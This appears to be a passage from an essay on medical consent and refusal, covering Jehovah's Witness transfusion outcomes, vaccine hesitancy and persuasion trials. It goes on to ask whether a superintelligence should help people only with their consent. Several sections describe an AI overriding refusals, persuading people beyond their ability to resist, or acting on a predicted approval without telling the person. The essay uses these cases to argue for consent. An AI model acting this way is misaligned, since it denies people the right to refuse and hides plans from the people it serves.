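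*Outcomes in cardiac surgery in 500 consecutive Jehovah's Witness patients* (Vaislic, Dalibon and colleagues, 2012) compared the first 250 Witnesses who had heart surgery at a French hospital with the next 250. Deaths within 30 days fell from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, even though the second group was on average 17 years older. Heart surgery improved for everyone over that period, so bloodless methods cannot account for the whole drop.

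If Witnesses could do this well without transfusions, some other patients were probably receiving blood they did not need. According to *Outcomes from cardiac surgery in Jehovah's witness patients*, reported transfusion rates in heart surgery range from 25 to 95 per cent. Differences between patients can hardly explain so wide a range. For decades many doctors gave blood whenever haemoglobin fell below 10 grams per decilitre, yet none of Carson's patients whose levels were between 7 and 8 died.

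Randomised trials could test this without the selection problems of the Witness studies. In 1999 Paul Hébert and colleagues reported a trial of 838 intensive care patients in Canada. Doctors transfused half of them when haemoglobin fell below 10 grams per decilitre and the other half only when it fell below 7. Within 30 days, about 23 per cent of the first group and 19 per cent of the second had died, a difference that could have been due to chance. In 2013 Càndid Villanueva and colleagues found a clearer benefit from waiting among 921 people with bleeding in the upper gut. Nine per cent died within six weeks when doctors transfused below 9 grams, compared with 5 per cent when they waited for 7.

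Waiting to give blood is not best for everyone. Carson later led a trial of 3,504 anaemic people who had just had a heart attack. Within a month, 16.9 per cent of those whose doctors held back blood until haemoglobin was low had died or had another heart attack, compared with 14.5 per cent of those given blood more freely. The difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but ignoring it would be rash.

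Witnesses were one reason for these trials, and another was the spread of HIV in the 1980s, which had made doctors warier of transfusion. But no ethical trial could have left patients at 4 grams to see how many died. Witnesses provided that evidence by refusing, and it helped other patients avoid transfusions they did not need. The evidence also changes our estimate of how much Witnesses lose by refusing. A stable patient who refuses blood at 8 grams is probably turning down a treatment that would not have helped her, so her refusal leaves hardly any suffering, but at 4 grams she may die because she refused.

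Substitutes help only if they are available when the patient needs them. In March 2026 the Witnesses began allowing members to store their own blood, which they can do from six weeks to five days before an operation (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). Critics pointed out that this does not help in an emergency, and many members live where hospitals cannot store blood. The later change on red cells could save far more lives if members accept red cells.

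### COVID-19 deaths among the unvaccinated

Refusing blood leads to relatively few deaths because few people refuse it and most of them never need it. Vaccine refusal can lead to far more deaths overall, even though each refuser takes a much smaller risk. Jia, Hanage and colleagues (2023), in *Estimated preventable COVID-19-associated deaths due to non-vaccination in the United States*, estimated that full vaccination would have prevented about 232,000 deaths among unvaccinated American adults between 30 May 2021 and 3 September 2022, when vaccines were readily available. Nearly 60 per cent of the preventable deaths were among people aged 65 or over.

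For each week and age group, Jia and colleagues subtracted the death rate among vaccinated people from the rate among unvaccinated people, then multiplied the difference by the number of unvaccinated people. Suppose that in one week COVID-19 killed 40 in every million unvaccinated people in their seventies and 5 in every million vaccinated people of that age. If two million people in their seventies were unvaccinated, vaccination would have prevented 70 deaths that week. The researchers did this for 30 states and cities with 68 per cent of the country's population, and scaled the result up to the whole country.

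This assumes that unvaccinated people, if vaccinated, would have died at the same rate as vaccinated people of their age. The estimate is too high if vaccinated people were healthier or more careful, and too low if more of the unvaccinated already had some immunity from a past COVID-19 infection. Jia and colleagues had no data to adjust for either, so their range of 214,000 to 250,000 understates the uncertainty. They also left out the infections that vaccination would have stopped people from passing on.

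Not all the unvaccinated had refused. Some could not take time off work, and some had never made up their minds. Refusal probably accounts for most of the deaths, but these data don't show the exact share.

Even if only 30 million adults had stayed unvaccinated, fewer than one in a hundred of them would have died for lack of the vaccine. Many could reasonably say afterwards that refusing had done them no harm.

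### Correcting false beliefs

Telling people the facts, the obvious alternative to force, does not always reduce these losses. In an experiment with 1,759 American parents, published by Brendan Nyhan and colleagues in 2014, none of four messages about measles, mumps and rubella made parents more willing to vaccinate a future child. The messages were a statement that there was no evidence that the vaccine causes autism, a description of the dangers of the diseases, pictures of sick children, and a story about a baby who nearly died of measles.

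The correction about autism changed what parents believed. But among those who were most hostile to vaccines at the start, the share who said they would probably vaccinate fell from about 70 to 45 per cent. Perhaps they gave up one objection and then thought harder about the others.

*A self-affirmation exercise does not improve intentions to vaccinate among parents* describes an attempt to solve this problem. Self-affirmation exercises ask people to reflect on values that matter to them, in the hope that unwelcome facts will then feel less threatening. The exercise did not make parents more willing to vaccinate, and those most hostile to vaccination reported slightly lower intentions after it, though this could have been chance.

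Later experiments have mostly failed to find that facts backfire, and Nyhan himself wrote in 2021 that such effects are rare. In *Safety Messaging Boosts Parental Vaccination Intention for Children Ages 5–11*, a short message about the safety of COVID-19 vaccines raised parents' intention to vaccinate their children by one point on a scale from 0 to 6. A longer message with the same content had no clear effect. However, each group had only about 50 parents, and the study, like Nyhan's, measured what parents said they would do, which may differ from what they did.

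### Talking to new mothers

A team in Quebec tried talking with parents using motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that therapists first developed for people with drug and alcohol problems. If a new mother says that so many injections at once seem too much for a baby, the interviewer asks what worries her most rather than contradicting her. He repeats her answer to check that he has understood, then asks whether she would like to hear what is known about it. He offers advice only if she agrees, and leaves the decision to her.

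*A postpartum vaccination promotion intervention using motivational interviewing techniques* (Gagneur, Lemaître and colleagues, 2018) tested a single 20-minute interview with mothers at a hospital in Sherbrooke, a day or two after the birth. The researchers checked the babies' vaccinations in the regional register rather than relying on the mothers' reports. At seven months, 75.9 per cent of the babies whose mothers had the interview were up to date, compared with 68.6 per cent of those whose mothers had not been approached, a gain of 7.3 percentage points. The gain was 5.7 points when the researchers also counted mothers who had agreed to the interview but never had it.

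The study was not randomised. The comparison group had more babies with older siblings, and such babies were more likely to fall behind. After adjustment for this and other differences, babies in the interview group were still about 8 per cent more likely to be up to date. Babies whose mothers declined the interview had about the same coverage as the comparison group, which makes it less likely that the interview had simply attracted keener parents. A 2019 follow-up by Gagneur's team found that the benefit lasted until the children were two.

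Intentions are a poor substitute for records, as the same programme shows. In an earlier report, the interview raised mothers' intention to vaccinate at two months by 15 per cent, but the register showed a gain in vaccination of only 3.2 percentage points at three months.

Randomised evidence is beginning to appear. *Promoting vaccination in the province of Québec* describes a trial that compares the interview with a leaflet at four hospitals and checks children's vaccination status at age three. *Promoting vaccination in maternity wards* (Gagneur, Battista and colleagues, 2019) reported that mothers in that trial were less hesitant after the interview than before it, but this comparison had no control group. *A postpartum intervention for vaccination promotion by midwives using motivational interviews*, a randomised trial in France, found that interviews by midwives reduced mothers' hesitancy.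 Less hesitant mothers seem more likely to vaccinate their children, but the Quebec figures suggest that many mothers who become less hesitant still don't.

About 31 per cent of the babies in the Sherbrooke comparison group were behind at seven months, so a gain of 5.7 to 7.3 points means the 20-minute interview helped roughly a fifth of the families who would otherwise have fallen behind. That is a good result for such a short interview, but some of these parents, like some who respond to a school deadline, probably needed only a reminder. The interview works by helping people resolve mixed feelings, so it would probably do less for parents who have none.

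It would probably also do less for Jehovah's Witnesses, most of whom refuse blood for reasons other than safety. Some do change their minds, though. One of the Dutch mothers who survived a severe haemorrhage refused blood at first and accepted it the next day.

### Conversations with a chatbot

A human interviewer needs training and can talk to only one mother at a time, but a chatbot could talk to millions. In 2025 Neil Sehgal and colleagues published a randomised trial of 930 parents in the United States, Canada and Britain who were hesitant about the HPV vaccine, which protects against cervical and other cancers. A three-minute conversation with a chatbot raised their stated intention to vaccinate by 7 to 10 points out of 100, compared with receiving no message. Parents who read official health materials instead did at least as well, and the effect of the materials lasted, whereas the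 chatbot's had faded 15 days later.

In a 2025 trial in China, Zhiyuan Hou and colleagues tested a vaccine chatbot with 2,671 parents of schoolgirls. Within two weeks, 7.1 per cent of the parents who could use the chatbot had got their daughter the HPV vaccine or booked an appointment, compared with 1.8 per cent of the others. That is a large relative gain, but more than nine in ten parents with the chatbot had still done neither. Some of those who acted may never have objected to the vaccine and just needed a prompt.

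The trials' findings may be compatible. Sehgal and colleagues compared a chatbot with good written information and found that the chatbot was no better. Hou and colleagues gave parents a chatbot to consult for two weeks, when they might have had no one else to ask. Neither trial shows that a chatbot can change the minds of people who have firmly decided against a vaccine.

### A simple model of what remains

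Persuasion and substitutes reduce the loss in different ways, and a simple model can show how they combine:

Remaining loss = people who could benefit × share refusing × share not persuaded × loss per refuser × share of the loss that no acceptable substitute prevents

Suppose that a treatment could help 1,000,000 people and would give each of them ten more years of life on average. Five per cent refuse it, and 70 per cent of those still refuse after someone has tried to persuade them. Substitutes that they accept prevent 60 per cent of the loss, so 40 per cent remains. These inputs are illustrative and do not describe any real treatment. They give:

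1,000,000 × 0.05 × 0.70 × 10 × 0.40 = 140,000 life-years

Without persuasion or substitutes, the loss would be 500,000 life-years. The table shows what each contributes.

| | No substitutes | Substitutes prevent 60% of the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody persuaded | 500,000 | 200,000 |
| 30% persuaded | 350,000 | 140,000 |

In this example, substitutes alone save twice as many life-years as persuasion alone. Using both saves less than the sum of the two, because someone who accepts the treatment no longer needs a substitute. Persuading 30 per cent of refusers also looks optimistic, judging by the Quebec interview.

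The model can underestimate the loss if the people who are hardest to persuade also accept the fewest substitutes. For example, half of the 50,000 refusers might be flexible, so that persuasion works on 60 per cent of them and substitutes prevent 90 per cent of the loss for the rest. The other half might be firm, so that persuasion works on none of them and substitutes prevent only 30 per cent of their loss. The averages across all refusers are the same as before, with 70 per cent not persuaded and 40 per cent of the loss not preventable by substitutes. But the flexible half would lose 10,000 life-years and the firm half 175,000, for a total of 185,000 instead of 140,000. Avoiding this error requires measuring how well substitutes work among the people who still refuse.

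The model also leaves out harm to other people, which may account for most of the harm from measles. It counts every lost year as a harm, but a Witness who fears for her eternal life is unlikely to agree that refusing a transfusion leaves her ten years worse off. Many Deaf people would deny that going without an implant is a loss. The model best fits people like Ela Pawlak, who, according to her daughter, wanted to live and objected only to the blood.

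### When the help becomes more powerful

Suppose a superintelligence offers a treatment for ageing that adds 100 healthy years instead of ten. If the other numbers stay the same, the remaining loss rises tenfold, to 1.4 million life-years. To keep it at 140,000, substitutes would have to leave only 4 per cent of the loss instead of 40. Refusals would therefore cause more loss than they do now unless substitutes improved as fast as the treatment.

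A helper able to cure ageing should also be good at finding alternatives to the treatments people refuse. Human researchers have struggled to replace even red cells. In 2008 Charles Natanson and colleagues pooled 16 trials of blood substitutes based on haemoglobin, and found that patients who received them were about 30 per cent more likely to die than patients in the comparison groups, many of whom received blood or standard fluids. That is a good reason for most people to avoid these products, but one may be better than nothing for a Jehovah's Witness who is bleeding to death and refuses blood. If a superintelligence designed a fluid that carried oxygen as safely as red cells and contained no blood, she could get nearly all the benefit of a transfusion while still refusing blood.

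This works because she wants what the transfusion would achieve. A man who believes that people should not live past a natural age would refuse the treatment for ageing in any form. The more effective the treatment, the more he loses by refusing it, if he loses anything. Another man, who wants to live longer but distrusts the superintelligence, would have no more reason to trust its substitutes. He might accept one that human doctors had tested themselves, but testing a treatment for ageing could take decades, and he might die before they finished.

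## Whether the medical precedents carry over to a superintelligence

No standard text appears to defend a rule of opt-in-only help from a superintelligence under that name. The AI Alignment Forum, a website where researchers discuss AI safety, has a topic page on consent. JenniferRM's one-sentence introduction to the page, *Consent*, describes consent as foundational to practical ethics in fields such as medicine, but the page lists only three posts. The best case for the rule is therefore probably still the argument from medical precedent, which holds that doctors are right to honour a capable, informed adult's refusal and that their reasons apply just as strongly to a superintelligence.

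### Medicine does not always wait for a yes

Most of the court cases support the claim that doctors must honour such refusals, though Denmark made an exception for Lindholm. But honouring a refusal is different from waiting for agreement, and doctors often treat people who have not agreed to treatment. They operate on unconscious patients by presuming consent, and on children with the consent of a parent or a judge. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, a review of the arguments about such tools, describes two standards for adults who have lost the capacity to decide, neither of which requires the patient's agreement. Substituted judgment means choosing what the patient would have chosen, while best interests means choosing what is best for his overall wellbeing.

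This supports opt-out help only for people who cannot answer. Medicine is roughly opt-out for adults in that position, but it is opt-in for capable adults. If a surgeon notices that a woman in the waiting room has a hernia, he can't repair it just because she hasn't objected. He has to ask her, since her silence may mean only that she has never thought about it.

A superintelligence could presumably ask almost every adult on Earth for consent and wait for the answers. If it followed medical practice, it would need a yes from nearly every adult before helping them, but it could save an unconscious woman who carried no card refusing treatment. This rule is weaker than strict opt-in-only help, and better, because hardly anyone who was unable to consent would want to be left to bleed to death.

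Some help reaches either everyone in a place or no one. Amodei points out that people might wipe out certain diseases by targeting the animals that carry them. They could infect mosquitoes with a bacterium that stops them from transmitting malaria, or eliminate the mosquitoes with gene drives, which spread a chosen gene through a wild population. He sees it as an advantage that this takes one or a few central actions instead of treating millions of people individually. But under a strict opt-in rule, a single villager who refused or never replied could block the measure and leave the whole district with malaria.

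The law on refusing surgery concerns what a doctor does to one person's body, so it gives little guidance on help that affects a whole community. Communities normally make those decisions politically, as when a city decides to chlorinate its water. A majority can still decide wrongly, because it may impose something on people who hate it or deny it to people who need it. But Malette's right to refuse her own transfusion could not reasonably justify letting one person block everyone else's protection from malaria.

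### Conly's case for coercion

The American philosopher Sarah Conly argues in *Against Autonomy* (2013) that people value autonomy too highly, and that governments are justified in forcing people to do what is good for them more often than most of us believe. According to *Against Paternalism*, a critical essay on Libertarianism.org, she relies on evidence from psychology and behavioural economics that people reason badly and make choices that are bad by their own standards. For example, they eat and borrow too much and save too little. A nudge such as automatic enrolment in a pension still lets them make the same mistake, so she thinks the state may sometimes have to remove the bad option.

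Conly limits paternalism to the means people use to reach their goals. *Against autonomy* (2014), a review of the book in *Contemporary Political Theory*, explains that the state would help people achieve their own goals without telling them what those goals should be. For example, if a smoker wants above all to see his grandchildren grow up, a ban on cigarettes serves his own goal. First Things' *Justifying Paternalism* quotes the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who says that Conly decides such cases by weighing costs and benefits instead of relying on abstract claims about the value of choice.

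Conly's reasoning fits Betty, the patient who turned down cancer surgery because she felt well, much better than it fits Malette. Betty presumably wanted to live and was mistaken about how to do it. Malette wanted to live too, but obeying God was also one of her goals, and the transfusion prevented her from achieving it. Someone could accept everything Conly says about human error and still think Shulman should have withheld the transfusion.

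*Coercive paternalism and back-door perfectionism*, a reply in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, questions whether the state can serve people's goals without choosing between them. Conly says she is not a perfectionist, someone who believes the state should promote objectively good ways of living. The reply argues that her policies may still impose a weighting on people's values that is not their own. A man may care about both a long life and a cigarette after dinner. If the state bans cigarettes for his sake, it decides how much each should matter to him. The reply concedes that coercion might be justified when people endanger their health only because of a cognitive error.

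That objection works well against governments, which know very little about how each smoker ranks his goals. A superintelligence might know a great deal about this, so Conly's case could become stronger as the helper improves. But force has drawbacks, and a superintelligence should have more alternatives to it. It might explain the risk so clearly that the smoker quits, or design a harmless cigarette. Someone who decides by weighing benefits against drawbacks should usually prefer either of these to a ban.

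### Amodei's opt-out problem

Amodei worries about bad decisions too, but he rejects coercion. Some people may turn down the benefits of AI, as opponents of vaccines turn down vaccines, and he calls this "the opt-out problem". He fears a vicious circle in which the people least able to make good decisions refuse the technologies that would help them decide better, so they fall further behind and might become a "dystopian underclass". He proposes improving people's understanding of science, perhaps with AI's help. He expects the problem to fade with time, because people often complain about new technology but mostly adopt it when they can choose for themselves.

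That forecast is plausible for consumer technology but less plausible for some medical treatments. Jehovah's Witnesses refused the main components of blood for about 80 years, until their leaders changed the rule. Measles vaccination rates among American kindergartners have been falling recently.

The vicious circle has no close parallel in medicine. A woman who declines a knee operation is just as able to decide about her other knee, but if she refuses a treatment that improves judgement, she makes every later decision without that improvement. Still, she decides no worse than she did before, and doctors have never asked for more than ordinary adult ability. If the standard of capacity rose to match people with enhanced minds, everyone who declined enhancement would lose the right to decline anything else. Anyone who wants to avoid coercion should therefore keep the standard where it is,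 even if that means accepting some choices that enhanced people would consider foolish.

North (2025), in *RDN on Dario 110125*, a commentary on Amodei's essay, observes that someone might reasonably opt out of AI's effect on truthfulness in social media but opt in to its health benefits. An underclass is somewhat less likely if people can refuse one kind of help without losing the rest. If a superintelligence offered its help only as a single package, many people who objected to one part would refuse all of it.

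### Mistakes, power and self-government

Whether medical precedents carry over depends mostly on why doctors should honour refusals. One reason is that a veto protects patients from doctors' mistakes. A superintelligence would presumably make far fewer medical mistakes, so this reason looks much weaker in its case.

A superintelligence's mistakes might all happen at once. Suppose a billion people see doctors who make mistakes independently, and 1 per cent of the patients, or ten million people, come to harm. The mistakes vary, and other doctors can notice and treat the damage. Now suppose a superintelligence gives a billion people the same treatment, which has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a hidden flaw that harms everyone who takes it. On average, this harms one million people, a tenth as many. But if the flaw is there, a billion people fall ill at the same time, and only those who refused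 the treatment stay healthy.

If a new treatment had a hidden flaw, refusers would be a kind of insurance for everyone else. An opt-in rule would also spread the treatment more slowly than an opt-out rule, leaving more time for a flaw to show, though a careful superintelligence could get most of this advantage by treating a few thousand volunteers first and waiting. The value of having some refusers also doesn't give any particular person a reason to refuse, any more than the value of having some firefighters gives a particular person a reason to become one.

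The danger that someone will abuse power over patients seems greater with a superintelligence. Malette could sue Shulman, and Pindo Mulla could take Spain to an international court, but people may have no such recourse against a machine more intelligent than any judge. In *Beneficent Intelligence*, the philosopher Alex John London and the computer scientist Hoda Heidari describe domination as a relationship in which one party has so much power over a person's information or circumstances that she does whatever it wants, regardless of her own values. That could happen even if the superintelligence had no bad intentions, because a company or government that controlled it might.

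A clear rule of consent makes abuse easier to recognise in a superintelligence that people can still correct. If the system treats a woman who said no, it has broken the rule, and its overseers don't need to decide whether the treatment was good for her. Without that rule, a system allowed to override people for their own good could defend almost any abuse as help. Critics can reply that the rule is useless against a superintelligence that means harm, because it would break the rule. That is probably true if nobody can stop it.

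The remaining reason to respect a refusal is that governing one's own life matters in itself. This reason does not depend on doctors' failings, so a more competent helper does not weaken it. A hard paternalist can still argue that the stakes have changed, since Shulman gave Malette only some more years in which to make choices, and a superintelligence might give her centuries.

London and Heidari's model suggests why extra years may not settle the matter. It scores how well a person's life goes on each of her considered goals separately and does not add the scores up. One option beats another only if it is at least as good for every goal and better for at least one. Her best options are those that no other available option beats. An interaction with an AI system is permissible only if, for each of those best options, she still has an option afterwards that is at least as good for every goal.

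Suppose a Jehovah's Witness has two goals, obeying God and living a long time. Refusing blood scores 10 for obedience and 1 for long life, while receiving it scores 4 and 9. Neither option beats the other on both goals, so both are among her best. A forced transfusion takes away the only option that scores 10 for obedience, so it violates London and Heidari's condition, and it would still do so if receiving blood scored 900 for long life. A blood substitute that scored 10 and 9 would beat both options, and offering it would count as assistance.

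The condition is very strict. It would forbid anyone from setting back one of her goals even slightly without her agreement, even to give her a thousand years of something else she wants. That seems excessive if she would barely notice the loss, but she could still agree to the trade, since the condition only stops others from making it for her.

Self-government also becomes harder to protect once the helper is better than people at nearly everything. A doctor who overrides a patient's refusal of a blood transfusion still leaves her to choose her job and her husband. A superintelligence might make those choices better than she would, too, so if greater competence justified overriding her, she would have few decisions left. A paternalist could reply that refusals should be overridden only to prevent death. In medicine, that might affect a few patients a year in each hospital. But ageing kills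 everyone who doesn't die of something else first, so the same rule would entitle a superintelligence that could cure ageing to give its most important treatment to everyone who refused it.

### Help redesigned until someone accepts it

Doctors usually have only one or two treatments to offer, so if a patient refuses, they must either force treatment on her or leave her untreated. A superintelligence could keep redesigning the treatment. This makes force harder to justify, because a helper that is better at finding alternatives can less often claim to have run out of them.

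A man who believes that people should not live past a natural age might still be glad to grow old without pain or dementia, since he would die at about the age he expected and lose nothing he valued.

Redesign can also be used to get round a refusal. An oxygen-carrying fluid that contains no blood removes what a Jehovah's Witness objects to, while giving her blood under a new name only hides it. Some products fall in between, such as haemoglobin taken from cattle, which some Witnesses accept and others do not. A redesign is fair if she would still accept the new version knowing exactly how it differed from the old one and why the superintelligence had changed it.

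Repeated offers are a subtler problem, because a person may agree only because he is tired of being asked. Suppose that each new version of an offer has a 5 per cent chance of getting a yes for this reason, even though none is better than the last. The chance that he refuses 50 in a row is 0.95^50, or about 8 per cent, so there is about a 92 per cent chance that he agrees at some point. Lord Donaldson worried about patients who give in to their relatives, and a superintelligence could keep asking for longer than most relatives would. A person should be able to tell it to stop asking unless he contacts it again.

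### Persuasion that almost nobody can resist

The experiments with chatbots and vaccines give no evidence that AI can persuade people who have firmly made up their minds. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could, but if it could, requiring it to obtain consent would protect people very little.

Consent is useful evidence that a treatment suits someone, judged by their own values, only if people it doesn't suit usually refuse. Suppose a treatment suits 100 patients and does not suit another 100. When an ordinary doctor explains it to them all, 90 of those it suits agree, as do 20 of the others. The treatment therefore suits 90 of the 110 who agree, or 82 per cent. When a superintelligence trying to get consent explains it instead, 99 of those it suits agree, as do 97 of the others. The treatment now suits 99 of the 196 who agree, or about 51 per cent. That is barely higher than the 50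 per cent among all 200 patients, so agreement is almost no evidence that the treatment suits someone.

The researcher Ramana Kumar thinks that forbidding lies and threats is not enough, because the difficulty goes deeper. *Consent across power differentials* (Kumar, 2024) is about how anyone can respect the wishes of a person over whom he has a great deal of control. Kumar sets aside selfishness and malice and considers a helper who sincerely cares. His example is a babysitter who knows from experience what the child will notice, feel and ask for in each situation. Whatever the babysitter does, he is partly choosing what the child will want, so any sign that he is respecting the child's wishes is one he could have produced himself, even by accident.

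A superintelligence could be in that position with adults. It has to mention the risks of an operation either before or after the benefits, and if it knows that one order will produce a yes and the other a no, it decides the patient's answer by choosing the order. Being honest isn't enough to make it neutral, and neither is staying silent, because silence has predictable effects too.

People could write the explanation of a treatment themselves, in advance, and use the same one for everyone, so that the superintelligence could not fit it to each person's weak points. But a standard leaflet explains things less well than a good teacher who knows the pupil, and some people would refuse treatment because of misunderstandings that a tailored explanation would have cleared up. That drawback seems acceptable for irreversible treatments, but probably not for a flu jab.

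Kumar puts more weight on what happens after the first answer. He wants people to be able to change their minds, notice things they could not have anticipated, and seek redress. He also suspects that the only full solution may be to reduce the difference in power, though he doubts anyone can remove it completely. One commenter on Kumar's essay was inclined to agree, and compared the problem to that of powerful people who try to avoid flatterers but only attract flatterers who are better at hiding it. Other commenters objected that a stronger party sometimes has a duty of care, and that a parent who gave up all power over a toddler would be abandoning the child. Neither side offered a method for adults. A separate human adviser, like the lawyers the Scottish court appointed for children, would at least give people someone to talk to whom the superintelligence had not chosen.

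### Predicting what a patient would want

Doctors also defer to patients because patients know their own values best. A superintelligence might know a patient's values better than her family does, and perhaps better than she does. Medical ethicists have debated a modest version of this possibility for more than a decade.

Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor in 2014. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes their plan to survey large numbers of people about their circumstances, their attitudes and the treatment they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model could then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. The usual alternative is to ask the patient's relatives. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues,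 2024) reports that relatives' guesses are only slightly better than chance when it is medically unclear which treatment is best.

*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* describes critics' objection that a decision about a patient's treatment should reflect her own values, not correlations with her age, race or income. Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, therefore proposed a personalised version. It would adapt a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to the patient's own emails, medical records and earlier answers to questions about treatment.

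The case of S illustrates the difference between the survey model and the personalised one. S is a woman of 26 who has been in a vegetative state for six months, and her husband and parents disagree about whether she would want tube feeding to continue. The survey model might find that most young women like her would not want it, while the personalised one might find, from things she had written, that she would.

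Nobody has yet built the full system. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that a simpler prototype by other researchers was correct up to 70.6 per cent of the time, about as good as relatives or slightly better. It also cites a model that used interviews to predict people's attitudes and values and scored about 85 per cent, close to how consistently people repeat their own answers after two weeks. So people's own answers are not a perfectly reliable guide to their views either, and it is easy to imagine a much better predictor than today's.

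Programs that predict patients' treatment preferences have been proposed for patients who cannot speak and have left no clear instructions, not for overruling a patient who is awake and refusing. Some patients also care about how others reach a decision about them, not just the result. A woman may want surgery and still object strongly to a computer reading her emails to find that out. If she most wants to decide for herself, an accurate program would predict that she wants to be asked.

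Earp and colleagues mention a better use of the predictor, suggested by other ethicists, for patients who can still decide. It could draft an advance directive for the patient to correct and approve. A superintelligence could likewise draft answers to a thousand questions that nobody has time to think through alone, which would save the patient work while leaving the consent to her.

Richard Healey's *Consent, Interaction, and the Value of Shared Understanding* (2022) gives another reason for wanting a person's actual agreement rather than a prediction of it. Healey questions the usual focus on autonomy and draws attention to the understanding that consent creates between people. Even an accurate prediction creates no such understanding, because only the helper knows about the prediction.

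The best-known proposal for AI along these lines, from a 2004 essay by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, goes much further than a hospital tool. It would have a superintelligence act on humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", which is roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more like the people they wished to be, so far as those wishes agreed. The superintelligence could work this out without asking anyone. But better-informed people might still want their actual refusals to count, in which case it would have to follow a rule of consent. Yudkowsky's proposal is compatible with either result, and nobody can check which is right without trusting the superintelligence's calculation.

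Nottingham's *We need to make ourselves people the models can come to* describes how this could go wrong on a smaller scale. An AI sees a way to benefit both itself and a person. It believes that she would approve if she were smarter, more reflective and less biased, but it doubts that she can understand this now and knows that she will act differently once she hears its reasoning. Nottingham expects AI systems to be in this position often. Such a system has a motive to go ahead without telling her, and she can't object to a plan she hasn't heard of, which is a good reason to require the system to ask.

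### Refusing today and accepting next month

Suppose a capable, informed man refuses an operation without which he will die tomorrow. A superintelligence advising his surgeons is 95 per cent sure that he would accept it in a month.

Without the operation he will be dead in a month, so the prediction could mean either that he would agree by then if something else kept him alive, or that if the surgeons operate today, he will be glad of it in a month. The second is weaker evidence of what he wants, because the operation and the recovery may change him. Earp and colleagues point out that what a patient says after regaining capacity may differ from what he would have said before losing it. A man who never lost capacity may also see things differently after treatment. If the treatment also improved his mood, his approval would be even weaker evidence.

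Being glad to be alive is also different from agreeing to the treatment. In 1973 a gas explosion in Texas killed Dax Cowart's father and left Cowart blind and severely burned. He begged his doctors to let him die, and they treated him by force for months. He later became a lawyer, married and said that he was happy, but he maintained for the rest of his life that the doctors had been wrong. A superintelligence that correctly predicted his happiness could still have been mistaken about his consent.

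That aside, the prediction is strongest if it means 95 per cent confidence that the man would truly agree. Operating on 100 such men would then save 95 who come to accept it and force treatment on five who never do. Not operating would let all 100 die, including the 95 who would have changed their minds. If the only wrong is treating the five, not operating is better only if each of those wrongs is more than 19 times as bad as one of the 95 deaths, which is hard to believe. Defenders of consent have to say that the surgeons would wrong all 100, because each man is refusing when they operate, and that his later approval does not undo this.

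*Predicting patient reported outcome measures* notes that algorithms can already predict preferences with more than 95 per cent accuracy in some kinds of advertising, though nobody had yet extended them to medical decisions like this one. Such accuracy would not by itself show that a program can predict what refusers want. If 95 per cent of patients accept an operation, a program that predicts "accept" for everybody is right 95 per cent of the time and wrong about every refuser. The superintelligence would need a record of being right about people who had refused, and such a record is hard to build because patients whose refusals doctors honoured have often died.

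The reason he would change his mind also matters. London and Heidari describe a man so deep in conversation that he steps onto a downtown train when he wants to go uptown. His friend drags him off. *Beneficent Intelligence* sets four conditions for this kind of paternalism. The friend must know what the man would choose if he were well informed and thinking properly, the man must be ignorant of some fact that would change his choice, there must be no way to tell him in time, and stopping him must not burden him more than the mistake would. London and Heidari think such cases are rare and warn that estimates of other people's values will often be wrong.

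If the patient refuses because he wrongly thinks the operation will paralyse him, the superintelligence has until tomorrow to correct him. If pain or panic keeps him from understanding the correction, he may lack capacity, and a soft paternalist would let the surgeons operate. But if he would accept next month only because his values will have changed by then, he is not ignorant of anything about the operation today. That future change doesn't justify overriding his refusal, just as a friend would not be justified in pulling him off a downtown train because he will want to go uptown in a month.

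In any of these cases the superintelligence can tell him what it expects and why, and ask whether he wants the surgeons to go ahead if he is very likely to agree in a month. Some people would say yes, like the man London and Heidari imagine, who installs software while sober to stop himself from sending messages when he is drunk. If the patient says yes, he has actually consented today. The superintelligence could also look for something he would accept that would keep him alive for the month, which human doctors could seldom find.

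If he hears all this, understands it and still says no, the surgeons should not operate. Some men who would have changed their minds will die as a result, and that is a serious loss. But operating would mean that a capable adult's answer counts only until a machine predicts a different one, and a superintelligence could make such predictions about anything he refused. It should still tell him what it predicts. If a superintelligence had foreseen in August 2026 that the Governing Body was about to leave the decision about red cells to each member's conscience, it could have told Isaac Valdez while he was awake, and he could have decided whether that changed his answer.
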